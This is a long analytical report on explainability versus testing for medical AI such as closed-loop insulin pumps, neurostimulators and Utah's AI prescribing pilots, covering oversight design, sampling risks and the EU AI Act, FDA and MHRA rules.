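| Detecting unfamiliar cases | Which patients and conditions the training data covered |
| Predicting untested failures | Which inputs the model relies on, and how |
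| Correcting bad doses that are within the limits | How the model turns inputs into a dose |

The last task matters because safeguards can miss a small error that a model makes repeatedly. Suppose a dosing network has learned to give users of one brand of pump half a unit too much insulin every night. The sensor is accurate and every dose is within the limits, so no check fails. On most nights glucose is 25 too low and nothing happens, but the same error could be dangerous after the user has gone for a long run. Logs from thousands of users might show that people with this brand have more low readings. To learn that the network uses the brand to set doses, somebody has to examine the network or test it with the brand changed.

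Marks and colleagues advise keeping any AI separate from the part of the device that handles limits, alarms and fallbacks. A developer could then replace the AI without changing the safeguards, and the limits would cap the harm a bad model could do. They also recommend confidence scores, automatic detection of cases unlike the training data, and a return to a proven mode if accuracy declines. The advice is sensible but largely untested in neurostimulators, because the ones on the market contain no AI.

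### NeuroXplain

Schopp and colleagues designed NeuroXplain to give overseers more of this insight. Their 2026 proposal would add a dashboard to Medtronic's Summit RC+S, the research implant that can apply a learned linear rule. Clinicians would see the brain signal over a chosen period, the patient's activity and symptoms, and the current stimulation settings. They would also see any new settings the AI recommends, with the supporting clinical evidence, expected benefit and possible side effects.

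Technicians would get a different view, where they could switch between models and compare their outputs and parameters. Patients would see the status of their treatment in plain language and could always switch the device off. The system would log any changes patients made to the sensors, so analysts would know when data might be missing. It would also record the AI's recommendations and each time a clinician overrode one.

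Clinicians would use the dashboard to consider the AI's recommendations at routine appointments. Between appointments, the implant would adjust the current without their approving each change. NeuroXplain is therefore decision support for choosing a closed-loop device's settings. It could help a clinician notice that a signal had become unreliable or that a recommendation rested on the wrong symptom. However, Schopp and colleagues illustrate the dashboard with dummy data, and a design does not show whether clinicians would notice these problems.

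Automatic labeling could hide over-reliance. The system would label a case "matched" when the clinician's decision is the same as the recommendation, and developers could use these labels to retrain the model. A clinician who accepted a bad recommendation without looking would produce the same label as one who had checked it carefully. The system could avoid this by recording the clinician's choice before showing the recommendation, at least for a sample of cases.

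### Utah's acne pilot and the limits of sampling

Prescribing software acts much less often than a pump, so a physician can check every decision at first and fewer later. In Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions after they are issued, and finally reviews only a weekly sample. Bruce reports that the second stage ends with the 500th patient, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes it as covering about 500 more patients.

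The software can also choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Patients check in weekly, and those who are not improving go to a clinician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) calls the year a "demonstration period" and states that the permission is not an endorsement.

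An older Utah pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 percent. Counting by class is sensible because a rarely used drug might otherwise hardly appear among the early cases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that reviewers score disagreements between the software and the physician for risk, and that the software must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

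In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the renewal pilot. The department refused, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it doesn't show that the later stages are safe.

Early review can easily miss rare errors. If the acne software makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 200, there is about a 61 percent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that none of the first 100 patients will be affected. After 500 patients, that chance falls to 8 percent, but for a mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 it is still 78 percent. Nolla Health's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests should have revealed about five of these rarer mistakes if the cases resembled Utah's patients and someone knew the right answers.

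A weekly sample can also miss a sudden problem. Suppose an update causes five bad prescriptions in one week, and reviewers check a random 10 percent. The chance that they miss all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Any they find will already have been issued. That delay is tolerable for most acne creams but would not be for insulin.

Larger samples would not solve every problem. A sample of issued prescriptions leaves out people whom the software wrongly turned away. Reviewers also rely on patients' photographs and answers, so if a patient forgot to mention an allergy, the reviewer may repeat the software's mistake. ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the software's recommendations. This would be weaker evidence if the clinicians saw the recommendations before forming their own opinions. At that rate, the first 100 patients would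 produce about four disagreements at most, too few to show which kinds of patient the software handles badly.

Explanations would be most useful to a reviewer who has found a bad prescription and needs to know whether there are others like it. Suppose the software mistook another skin condition for acne. If it had recorded the diagnosis and marked the part of the photograph it relied on, the reviewer could check that part and search for patients with similar records. Reviewers could also use such records to find suspicious cases, such as prescriptions based on a blurred image, and add them to the random sample.

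In an ordinary case, an explanation takes time to read and may lead the reviewer to accept a mistake. Reviewers could first choose a treatment based on the photographs and answers, then open the explanation only if the software chose a different one.

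## Does safe adoption require understanding, or is testing enough?

Dose limits, sensor checks and reviews of past prescriptions can protect patients even if nobody understands the model. Many writers still think that people must understand how a system reaches its outputs before a hospital can safely adopt it to dose or stimulate patients. They expect understanding to expose hidden faults, help users rely on the system to the right degree, allow patients to give informed consent, make someone answerable for harm, and persuade clinicians to use the system. Each claim needs its own evidence because each depends on different people understanding the system. A developer who understands a pump's software may find a fault in it, but that doesn't give the patient a better basis for consent.

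Persuading clinicians to use a system leads to adoption, but not necessarily safe adoption. Adoption is safe if the system works well enough for that hospital's patients and if staff don't follow it where it fails. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. Such a placebo would increase the use of a dangerous pump as readily as the use of a good one.

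### Finding hidden faults

The claim that understanding exposes faults is most convincing when applied to developers. Afroogh and colleagues mention sepsis prediction models that physicians relied on too much and that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of the disease. Suppose such a model has learned that doctors order a certain blood test when they already suspect sepsis. It would score well on past records, but its alerts would add nothing to what doctors already suspected. If the hospital began ordering the test for everyone, the alerts would become useless. Someone who knew that the model relied on the test order could predict both problems, which its accuracy on past records would not reveal.

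London draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. He argues that the model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, which for asthma patients often meant intensive care. The danger came from using that prediction to decide who needed care. On this view, people have to understand what question the data can answer, which they can do without understanding the model. He is right about where the danger came from, but the researchers discovered the mismatch by reading a rule, and they might not have thought to ask about asthma otherwise.

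Even critics of post-hoc explanation accept that it can help with audits. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) oppose requiring explanations of individual outputs. Yet Ghassemi has argued, in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, that people should use explanations to catch systems' flaws and biases.

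### Trust, reliance and use

Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence in a system, and reliance as practical dependence on its consistent, checkable performance. Understanding a system would help people rely on it to the right degree if they could then tell where it fails. Experiments with clinicians provide little evidence that post-hoc explanations help them do this.

Babic and colleagues argue that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. Users also tend to interpret explanations to fit what they already believe. For example, a clinician who sees "high temperature" near the top of a list may conclude that the dosing network has recognised an infection and allowed for it, when it may have done neither.

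A plain statement of where a system works could be more useful than an explanation of how it works. A clinician who knows that nobody has tested a controller during pregnancy has a reason not to rely on it for a pregnant patient, even without understanding the network.

Explanations might still be worth having if clinicians refused to use good systems without them. Afroogh and colleagues describe a system called Kuro that was 90 percent accurate but had only 10 percent user engagement. But they also report that people's acceptance of algorithms depends less on understanding the calculations than on factors such as the difficulty of the task and whether users can modify the recommendations. Babic and colleagues point to growing evidence that people accept an algorithm's predictions more readily if they can interact with it. Their example is a computer aid that a doctor and prospective parents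 can use together to see how uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitating an extremely premature baby.

### Answering for harm

Some ethicists fear that black-box models will create responsibility gaps, because a doctor who cannot explain a recommendation cannot fairly be blamed for it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they typically cannot fully explain how the scanners work. They think doctors need only sufficient control and enough understanding of how the machine works. But doctors can often see that a scan is blurred, while they cannot tell from the number alone that an insulin dose of 1.9 units is wrong.

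A readable model generally helps investigators trace a mistake. Babic and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations can make this harder, especially when a system has several components and each is a black box. Suppose an insulin pump uses one network to estimate glucose, another to detect meals and a third to set the dose. If each network's explanation is right 90 percent of the time, and errors in the explanations are independent, all three explanations will be right in about 73 percent of cases.

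Finding the cause of an injury is also separate from deciding who should answer for it. A manufacturer could accept responsibility for every dose its software computes, even if nobody could explain the doses. At a discussion in London in February 2026, companies working on healthcare AI worried that clinicians could become "liability sinks", people who take the blame for errors that a system helped to cause. Explanations could make this worse, since a manufacturer might argue that a clinician who had seen one should have noticed the error.

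### The case for testing

London's main argument, published in 2019, is that doctors have never waited to learn how treatments work before using them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

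London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation. Under his demanding proposal, regulators would restrict each system to tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. Developers would test it on data from varied settings and look for conditions in which it fails. Trials would then compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits would continue after release.

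Durán and Jongsma supply a theory of knowledge to go with this. Under computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary black box that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff could show that it is reliable by:

- comparing its results with known solutions and with experimental data;
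- checking whether a result reflects core features of the model or is a by-product of how someone built it;
- examining its record of successes and failures;
- asking experts to judge it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box with a second algorithm only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the second algorithm is trustworthy. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it has little force against the insulin correction rule, which needs no second algorithm. Their position on transparency also shifts. They state that reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable.

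"Most of the time" is too low a standard for a device that acts all day. A pump that computes a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a 1 percent error rate would mean about three mistakes daily. Durán and Jongsma do not think that reliability alone justifies acting on a result. If an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once while another waits for symptoms to avoid side effects, and both can justify their choice on grounds of safety. So they want people to deliberate over each recommendation. A closed-loop device acts without waiting for that deliberation, so their argument supports black boxes in decision support better than in pumps.

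Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require more clinical trials for higher-risk devices. They compare medical AI to approved drugs, which many physicians prescribe without knowing how the trials worked, because they trust the experts who examined them. But they report that, as of 2021, most AI devices cleared in the United States had only needed to be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. Doctors therefore could not assume that these devices had been tested the way drugs are.

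Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. If software decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate, so that the rules are known in advance.

Ghassemi and colleagues also favour testing. They call for "thorough and rigorous validation" across as many different populations as possible, as quoted in the Error Statistics blog post *The AI/ML Wars*. They point out that numerous randomised trials have found paracetamol safe and effective, although scientists still disagree about how it works.

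Afroogh and colleagues use the same drug to argue for replacing explanation with verification. Experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify its performance. Patients would rely on the certified system because they trust the experts, much as they rely on a pharmacist. Developers would still study how models work internally to find and correct mistakes. But experts cannot verify each dose from a closed-loop device before the patient receives it, so the certificate's reliability depends on the quality of the earlier tests. And for treatments such as vasopressors in sepsis, experts don't agree on a correct dose to test against.

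### What trials miss

In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) hold that every system needs thorough evaluation, and that whether it also needs explanations depends on its use. Software that speeds up scan reconstruction may need none, while a tool that predicts complications may need them so that a doctor can discuss the risks with a patient.

They also doubt that we can rely on trials as much as London and others do. Trials often leave out the kinds of patients doctors see in practice, and their results can go out of date. To show how much the setting matters, Durán and Jongsma cite Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments and was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

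Trials, like early reviews of prescriptions, can also miss rare failures. Suppose an insulin controller has a fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000 every three months. A three-month trial with 300 people has a 97 percent chance of missing it (0.9999³⁰⁰). If a million people then use the controller, the fault will harm about 100 of them every three months.

A trial also tests one version of a model under one set of conditions. A manufacturer can test a new version before releasing it, but a model that keeps learning could change again before a trial ends. Even a fixed model may become less reliable when its inputs change, for instance when patients switch to a new glucose sensor.

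The comparison with drugs is weaker than it first appears. Every paracetamol tablet contains the same molecule, and although scientists may not fully know how it relieves pain, they know how the liver breaks it down, why an overdose damages the liver, and which antidote works. Doctors can use this knowledge to treat patients unlike those in the trials, such as people with liver disease. They have no comparable knowledge when a neural network is used on an unfamiliar kind of patient. Cinà and colleagues add that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because someone has to control the ways the machines can fail. They also see ignorance of how a treatment works as a gap that research should fill, not as a reason to accept more ignorance elsewhere.

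These are good reasons to doubt that trials are enough, but post-hoc explanations do not necessarily catch what trials miss. A SHAP plot would not reveal the one-in-10,000 fault unless somebody happened to examine an affected case. Readable rules have an advantage here because anyone can see from the correction rule that the dose never rises as glucose falls. Trials could not establish that for a neural network, however many patients they enrolled, though a computer can sometimes prove such a property without anyone understanding how the network works.

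Cinà and colleagues also say, without giving figures, that developers discard the vast majority of models before trials because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. If so, this screening probably protects patients from some bad models, but London's examples suggest that it could also eliminate good ones, since doctors' ideas of what is plausible have been badly wrong before.

Error Statistics offers a standard that both sides can use, the severe test. A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. A trial of 300 people is a severe test of the claim that a pump has no common faults, but it could easily miss rare ones. Similarly, an explanation method that could not have revealed a bias gives no evidence that the model is unbiased. Understanding a system can make tests more severe by showing people where to look,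 as with the dosing network that relied on the brand of pump.

Regulators can also gather evidence in stages. In September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that advises the UK's medicines and devices regulator, recommended staged authorisations. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares them to the plates that learner drivers display. Staging could limit how many people a rare fault harms before somebody notices it, but only if hospitals report failures and the model stays the same long enough for the evidence to apply.

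### Do machines face a stricter standard than doctors?

Doctors' reasoning is also partly opaque. London compares clinical judgement to a neural network in the clinician's head, whose associations colleagues often cannot inspect. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that AI must be more transparent than humans, whose reasons for their decisions people usually accept after the fact.

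There are good reasons to treat AI systems somewhat differently from doctors. Colleagues can question a doctor, and a doctor baffled by a case can stop and ask for help. An AI system's mistakes can also affect more people. If one doctor misjudges insulin doses for people with kidney disease, the harm is mostly confined to that doctor's patients, but the same error in a pump used by a million people puts every user with kidney disease at risk at once. Cinà and colleagues cite how quickly AI can spread as a reason to oversee it more closely than other treatments. That seems right, but closer oversight could mean larger trials and better monitoring as well as explanations.

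Comparing the accuracy of machines and doctors also requires care. Error Statistics considers a choice between a machine that succeeds 90 percent of the time and a doctor who succeeds 80 percent of the time, and points out that the doctor may be getting the hardest cases. The invented figures below show how much this can matter.

| | Success in easy cases | Success in hard cases | Share of cases that are hard | Overall success |
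|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 92% | 50% | 5% | 90% |
| Doctor | 95% | 65% | 50% | 80% |

The doctor is better than the machine at both kinds of case but looks worse overall. A trial that assigned patients at random would avoid this error without requiring anyone to explain how the machine or the doctor reaches decisions.

### What clinicians say they need

For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025), Schopp, Starke and Ienca interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland who work with closed-loop devices for neurological and psychiatric disorders: 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists.

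| View or concern | Clinicians, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Concerned about the system's outputs, such as their safety and benefit to patients | 11 |
| Saw little value in technical details, such as the type of algorithm or number of layers | 9 |
| Thought charts and summaries would help them understand the training data | 9 |
| Wanted AI to support clinical judgement, not replace it | 8 |
| Stressed clearly defined safety boundaries | 7 |
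| Accepted that AI models are opaque and were open to using them anyway | 6 |
| Doubted that training data could cover the full range of symptoms | 4 |
| Raised formal explanation methods, such as rankings of inputs, without prompting | 3 |

Several of these clinicians already work much as London describes. Four said that some biological signals are too complex to understand fully even without AI, and two of them reported that clinicians often set some stimulators by trial and error. One clinician thought it overrated for doctors to verify how a machine had reached its result, but said that engineers need a good understanding so that they can repair the technology and decide when to retire it.

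Another clinician described an algorithm whose predictions depended heavily on a certain hormone level. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician recognised it as "complete nonsense", because the hormone level only indicated that a patient was taking a drug reserved for the very sick. Few of the interviewees asked which inputs mattered to a model, but this clinician caught the fault because somebody had revealed that information.

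The clinicians were also more inclined to trust recommendations that matched their own reasoning or "gut feeling". This is a poor test of a system because software that always agreed with its user would pass without adding anything. Clinicians would also trust software less when it correctly disagreed with them, which is when it would be most useful.

Schopp and colleagues acknowledge that interviews with 20 people cannot represent clinicians in general. All but two of the participants were men. The counts come from open conversations, so the other 17 did not necessarily oppose formal explanation methods. Since hardly any of these devices use AI in routine care, the clinicians were mostly imagining what they would need.

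Other professionals may want to understand more. The UK commission heard from 117 people in 31 healthcare organisations and professional networks, and a recurring theme was that clinicians should be able to understand how AI systems generate their outputs. They discussed a wide range of AI tools, many of which advise a clinician who then has to defend the decision. A neurologist who sets limits for a stimulator does not have to defend each pulse, which may explain part of the difference.

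### What patients need to know

To give informed consent to a closed-loop device, patients need to know how likely it is to help, what could go wrong, what the alternatives are, and how to stop it. They can learn all this without knowing anything about a network's weights. Trials are the best source for likely benefits and common harms.

Patients need to know what the system is trying to achieve. Durán and Jongsma discuss software that ranks treatments by how long they extend life, which could fail a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. They blame the lack of choice, not the opacity of the model, and would have the software list several suitable treatments with their risks. The patient would still need to know that the ranking was by length of life, which a developer can disclose without explaining the network. Likewise, someone considering a brain stimulator might accept more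 tremor in return for clearer speech, so they should know which symptoms the device responds to.

One clinician interviewed by Schopp and colleagues thought that AI and its training data were irrelevant to 99.9 percent of patients. But the researchers warn that explanations that satisfy clinicians may not be enough for patients, particularly when a device acts autonomously on a person's body or mind.

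Henrietta Hughes, deputy chair of the UK commission, told Healthcare Management that patients want to know when AI is in use, that it supports clinicians instead of replacing them, and that someone is clearly accountable if things go wrong. In March 2026 the charity National Voices held workshops for the commission with 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. Participants put accountability for harm ahead of technical explainability, and wanted plain information, a person to talk to and the option to refuse. Those with a learning disability also wanted clear proof of safety.

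Workshop participants discussed software for taking notes, booking appointments and making diagnoses, so they might answer differently about implants. Someone whose mood changes after a stimulator adjusts itself may badly want to know why. Closed-loop devices are also hard to reconcile with the wish that AI should not replace clinicians, because they are designed to act between appointments.

Patients who accept testing instead of explanation must trust whoever does the testing. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that current UK regulation is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. The 761 responses came from people and organisations who chose to reply, so they do not measure public opinion. Regulators could give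 patients better grounds for trust by publishing who took part in each device's trials, how often the device failed, and what the manufacturer has changed since. A patient deciding whether to accept an implant would probably learn more from that than from a chart of which brain signals most affected its output.

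## What does the law require to be explained?

A law could require the manufacturer of a dosing device to use an interpretable model, explain each dose, or document how it built and tested the device. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom rely mainly on documentation. Some people also have a right to reasons for a decision about them, but that right is better suited to decisions such as refusing a loan than to setting an insulin dose.

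### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, and Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the EU's law on medical devices. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, which is true of most of them. EU device law puts closed-loop treatment devices in its highest risk class, so an automated insulin pump needs this assessment.

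Article 13 concerns what the manufacturer owes the deployer, meaning the hospital or other professional user. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The manufacturer must also supply instructions that cover:

- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks;
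- where applicable, any ability of the system to provide information that helps explain its output;
- when appropriate, its performance for particular groups, and information about its input and training data;
- any changes to the system that the manufacturer had already planned at the first assessment;
- human oversight, maintenance, and how to read the logs.

Nearly all of this documents the system as a whole. The item on explaining outputs is required only "where applicable", so a manufacturer whose device has no explanation function seems to have nothing to describe under it.

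The general duty to make outputs interpretable has no such qualification, but its meaning is unclear. On a narrow reading, a clinic can interpret "1.9 units" if it knows how accurate such doses have been and when to distrust them. On a broad reading, the clinic must also be able to find out why the network produced 1.9. The Act's preamble gives the broad reading some support, since *Recital 72*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, calls for designs that enable deployers to understand how a system works. But recitals only guide interpretation, and a general description of the network might satisfy this one.

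A manufacturer could satisfy either reading with a black-box model and post-hoc explanations. Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct, but it sets no test of whether a device's explanations are faithful to its model.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account if available.

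Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on automated output. A warning in the manual might be enough to meet this requirement. The required safe stop is harder to provide, because an insulin pump needs a fallback that still delivers some insulin.

### Who has a right to an explanation?

Article 86 comes closest to requiring an explanation of an individual output. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed in Annex III. Medical devices are normally classed as high-risk under Annex I, so the right does not cover them.

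Annex III does cover a few medical systems, including software that triages emergency patients, some of which is also a medical device, and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A patient could therefore demand an explanation if a health authority used such software to refuse them an insulin pump, but not for a dose from a pump they already had. Adding pumps to Annex III might not give patients that right, because Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer makes based on an output, and no deployer decides on each dose.

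The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, wants these explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively. This standard, set out in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), is higher than the one in the article's wording. For example, someone refused a pump might learn that a low score led to the refusal but not which facts to dispute.

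Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes the existing law to be mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

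In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result could be. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

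The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as one stating the glucose level at which a dose would have been smaller. The ruling also implies that the explanation must be faithful, since it must describe what the company actually did. An interpretable model would make such an explanation easier to write, but the patient would still need it in plain words.

It is unclear whether an insulin dose counts as a decision of this kind. A dose can affect someone at least as seriously as a refused phone contract, and no person takes part in choosing it. But the right applies against whoever controls the data processing. If a pump computes doses without sending data to anyone, the patient may have nobody to ask for an explanation.

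When a clinician approves a system's recommendation, the decision usually does not count as solely automated. But the EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A hospital whose doctors accept nearly every dose a system recommends might therefore owe its patients an explanation.

### When the AI Act will apply to devices

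Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties by a year, to 2 August 2028. For the uses in Annex III, the duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

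The amendment keeps AI medical devices in the high-risk class. The European Parliament had wanted to move all the listed product laws to a part of Annex I where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the final text did this only for machinery. The amendment excludes components from the high-risk class if they serve only convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health. A network that sets insulin doses clearly remains high-risk, because its failure could harm the patient.

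Many devices will not have to comply for years anyway. Cuatrecasas explains that a manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that released a pump in July 2028 would therefore have a reason to avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but that may not cover a pump that a patient wears at home.

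The Commission could also narrow these duties before they apply. By 2 August 2027, it must specify which requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection, and these could include Articles 13 and 14.

In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed making device law the main framework for AI medical devices, with only a limited role for the AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that several governments supported this in June, while some wanted to expand the proposed powers to set AI requirements for devices. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's wider proposal.

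In December 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that includes streamlined rules for devices with AI (The Brussels Times, *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus*, 2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament adopts its own position, which it aimed to vote on in early 2027. If the proposal becomes law before August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to an insulin pump.

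### The American exemption for software that shows its basis

In the United States, a developer can sometimes avoid device regulation by explaining its software's recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to an insulin pump and to an example from the FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

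| Condition | Automated insulin pump | Software that lists treatment options for kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors | Fails, because repeated glucose readings are a pattern | Meets it by using a diagnosis and test results |
| Works with medical information, such as records and guidelines | Fails, for the same reason | Meets it |
| Supports a clinician's decision without directing it | Fails, because it doses the patient itself | Meets it by offering several options |
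| Lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation | Fails, because nobody has time to review a dose | Meets it by showing the guidelines, how the patient fits them, and any missing data |

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the patients in the training data resemble their own. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. These recommendations don't require an interpretable model. They apply however complex or secret the software is, and the guidance lists AI among the methods a developer might describe.

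The FDA does expect some account of individual recommendations. In one of its examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would regulate this software as a device partly because clinicians cannot see which key variables influenced a recommendation. They also lack a full list of the inputs and cannot tell whether the developer tested the algorithm on independent data.

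A developer could use a SHAP chart to supply the key variables. The guidance sets no test of whether the chart matches the model, and it suggests usability testing only in some cases. Under the statute, the exemption depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, which is easier to show than whether they catch its mistakes. The exemption therefore replaces the regulator's review with a safeguard that has performed poorly in experiments, which is a bad substitution when the advice could seriously harm a patient.

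The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions from being regulated as a device, because clinicians have little time to check its advice and are more likely to follow it automatically. Sepsis alarms are therefore devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has moved this limit from the third condition for exemption to the fourth without defining "time-critical".

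The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate. A clinician who sees only one option has nothing to compare it with, so an explanation of the basis for the recommendation matters more.

Being readable does not by itself exempt software from regulation as a device. The FDA counts an app that calculates a patient's mealtime insulin as a device because a patient uses it and the decision is urgent. An app that ran only the correction rule would be a device for the same reasons.

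### What the FDA asks of devices

The FDA mainly wants evidence that software that counts as a device is safe and effective. In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator published joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. They ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available, which allows for devices whose logic the manufacturer cannot provide. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 suggests that manufacturers also publish a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits.

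The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices does not favour readable controllers over neural networks, since it makes no specific recommendations on machine learning.

In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain the dosing network in its insulin pump for a new glucose sensor, and commit to releasing the new version only if it made dangerous errors no more often than the old one on a fixed set of test cases. The manufacturer could then update the pump without a new application if it followed the plan.

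Such a plan relies on testing and does not require anyone to understand why the retrained network gives different doses. The network could start to depend on the brand of sensor and still pass if most of the test cases came from one brand. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring test cases from every brand, but somebody would first have to suspect that brand might matter.

### The UK regulator's working group

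The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats AI as a medical device if its purpose is medical, such as diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. It convened clinicians, regulators and data scientists to consider explanations in decision support. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In four workshops, the group discussed three models that predicted heart attacks from 22 variables. The data described 10,000 synthetic patients modelled on anonymised medical records.

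| Model | Share of heart attacks detected | Share of high-risk predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a linear model | 78% | 46% |
| Random forest | 83% | 83% |
| Neural network | 75% | 43% |

Alattal and colleagues say that developers should prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well as a black box. On these figures, that rules out the neural network, which did worse than logistic regression on both measures. The principle is harder to apply to the random forest, which did best. A random forest is in practice a black box, although Alattal and colleagues describe it as keeping the interpretability of decision trees. A regulator who adopted the principle would have to say which models count as interpretable and how large a difference in performance is acceptable.

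The group also considered a pilot study in which explanations of individual cases increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy. It worried that clinicians might rely too much on the AI, which could harm patients and create legal problems. Alattal and colleagues still call explanation methods crucial to safety, but a gain in overall accuracy does not establish that.

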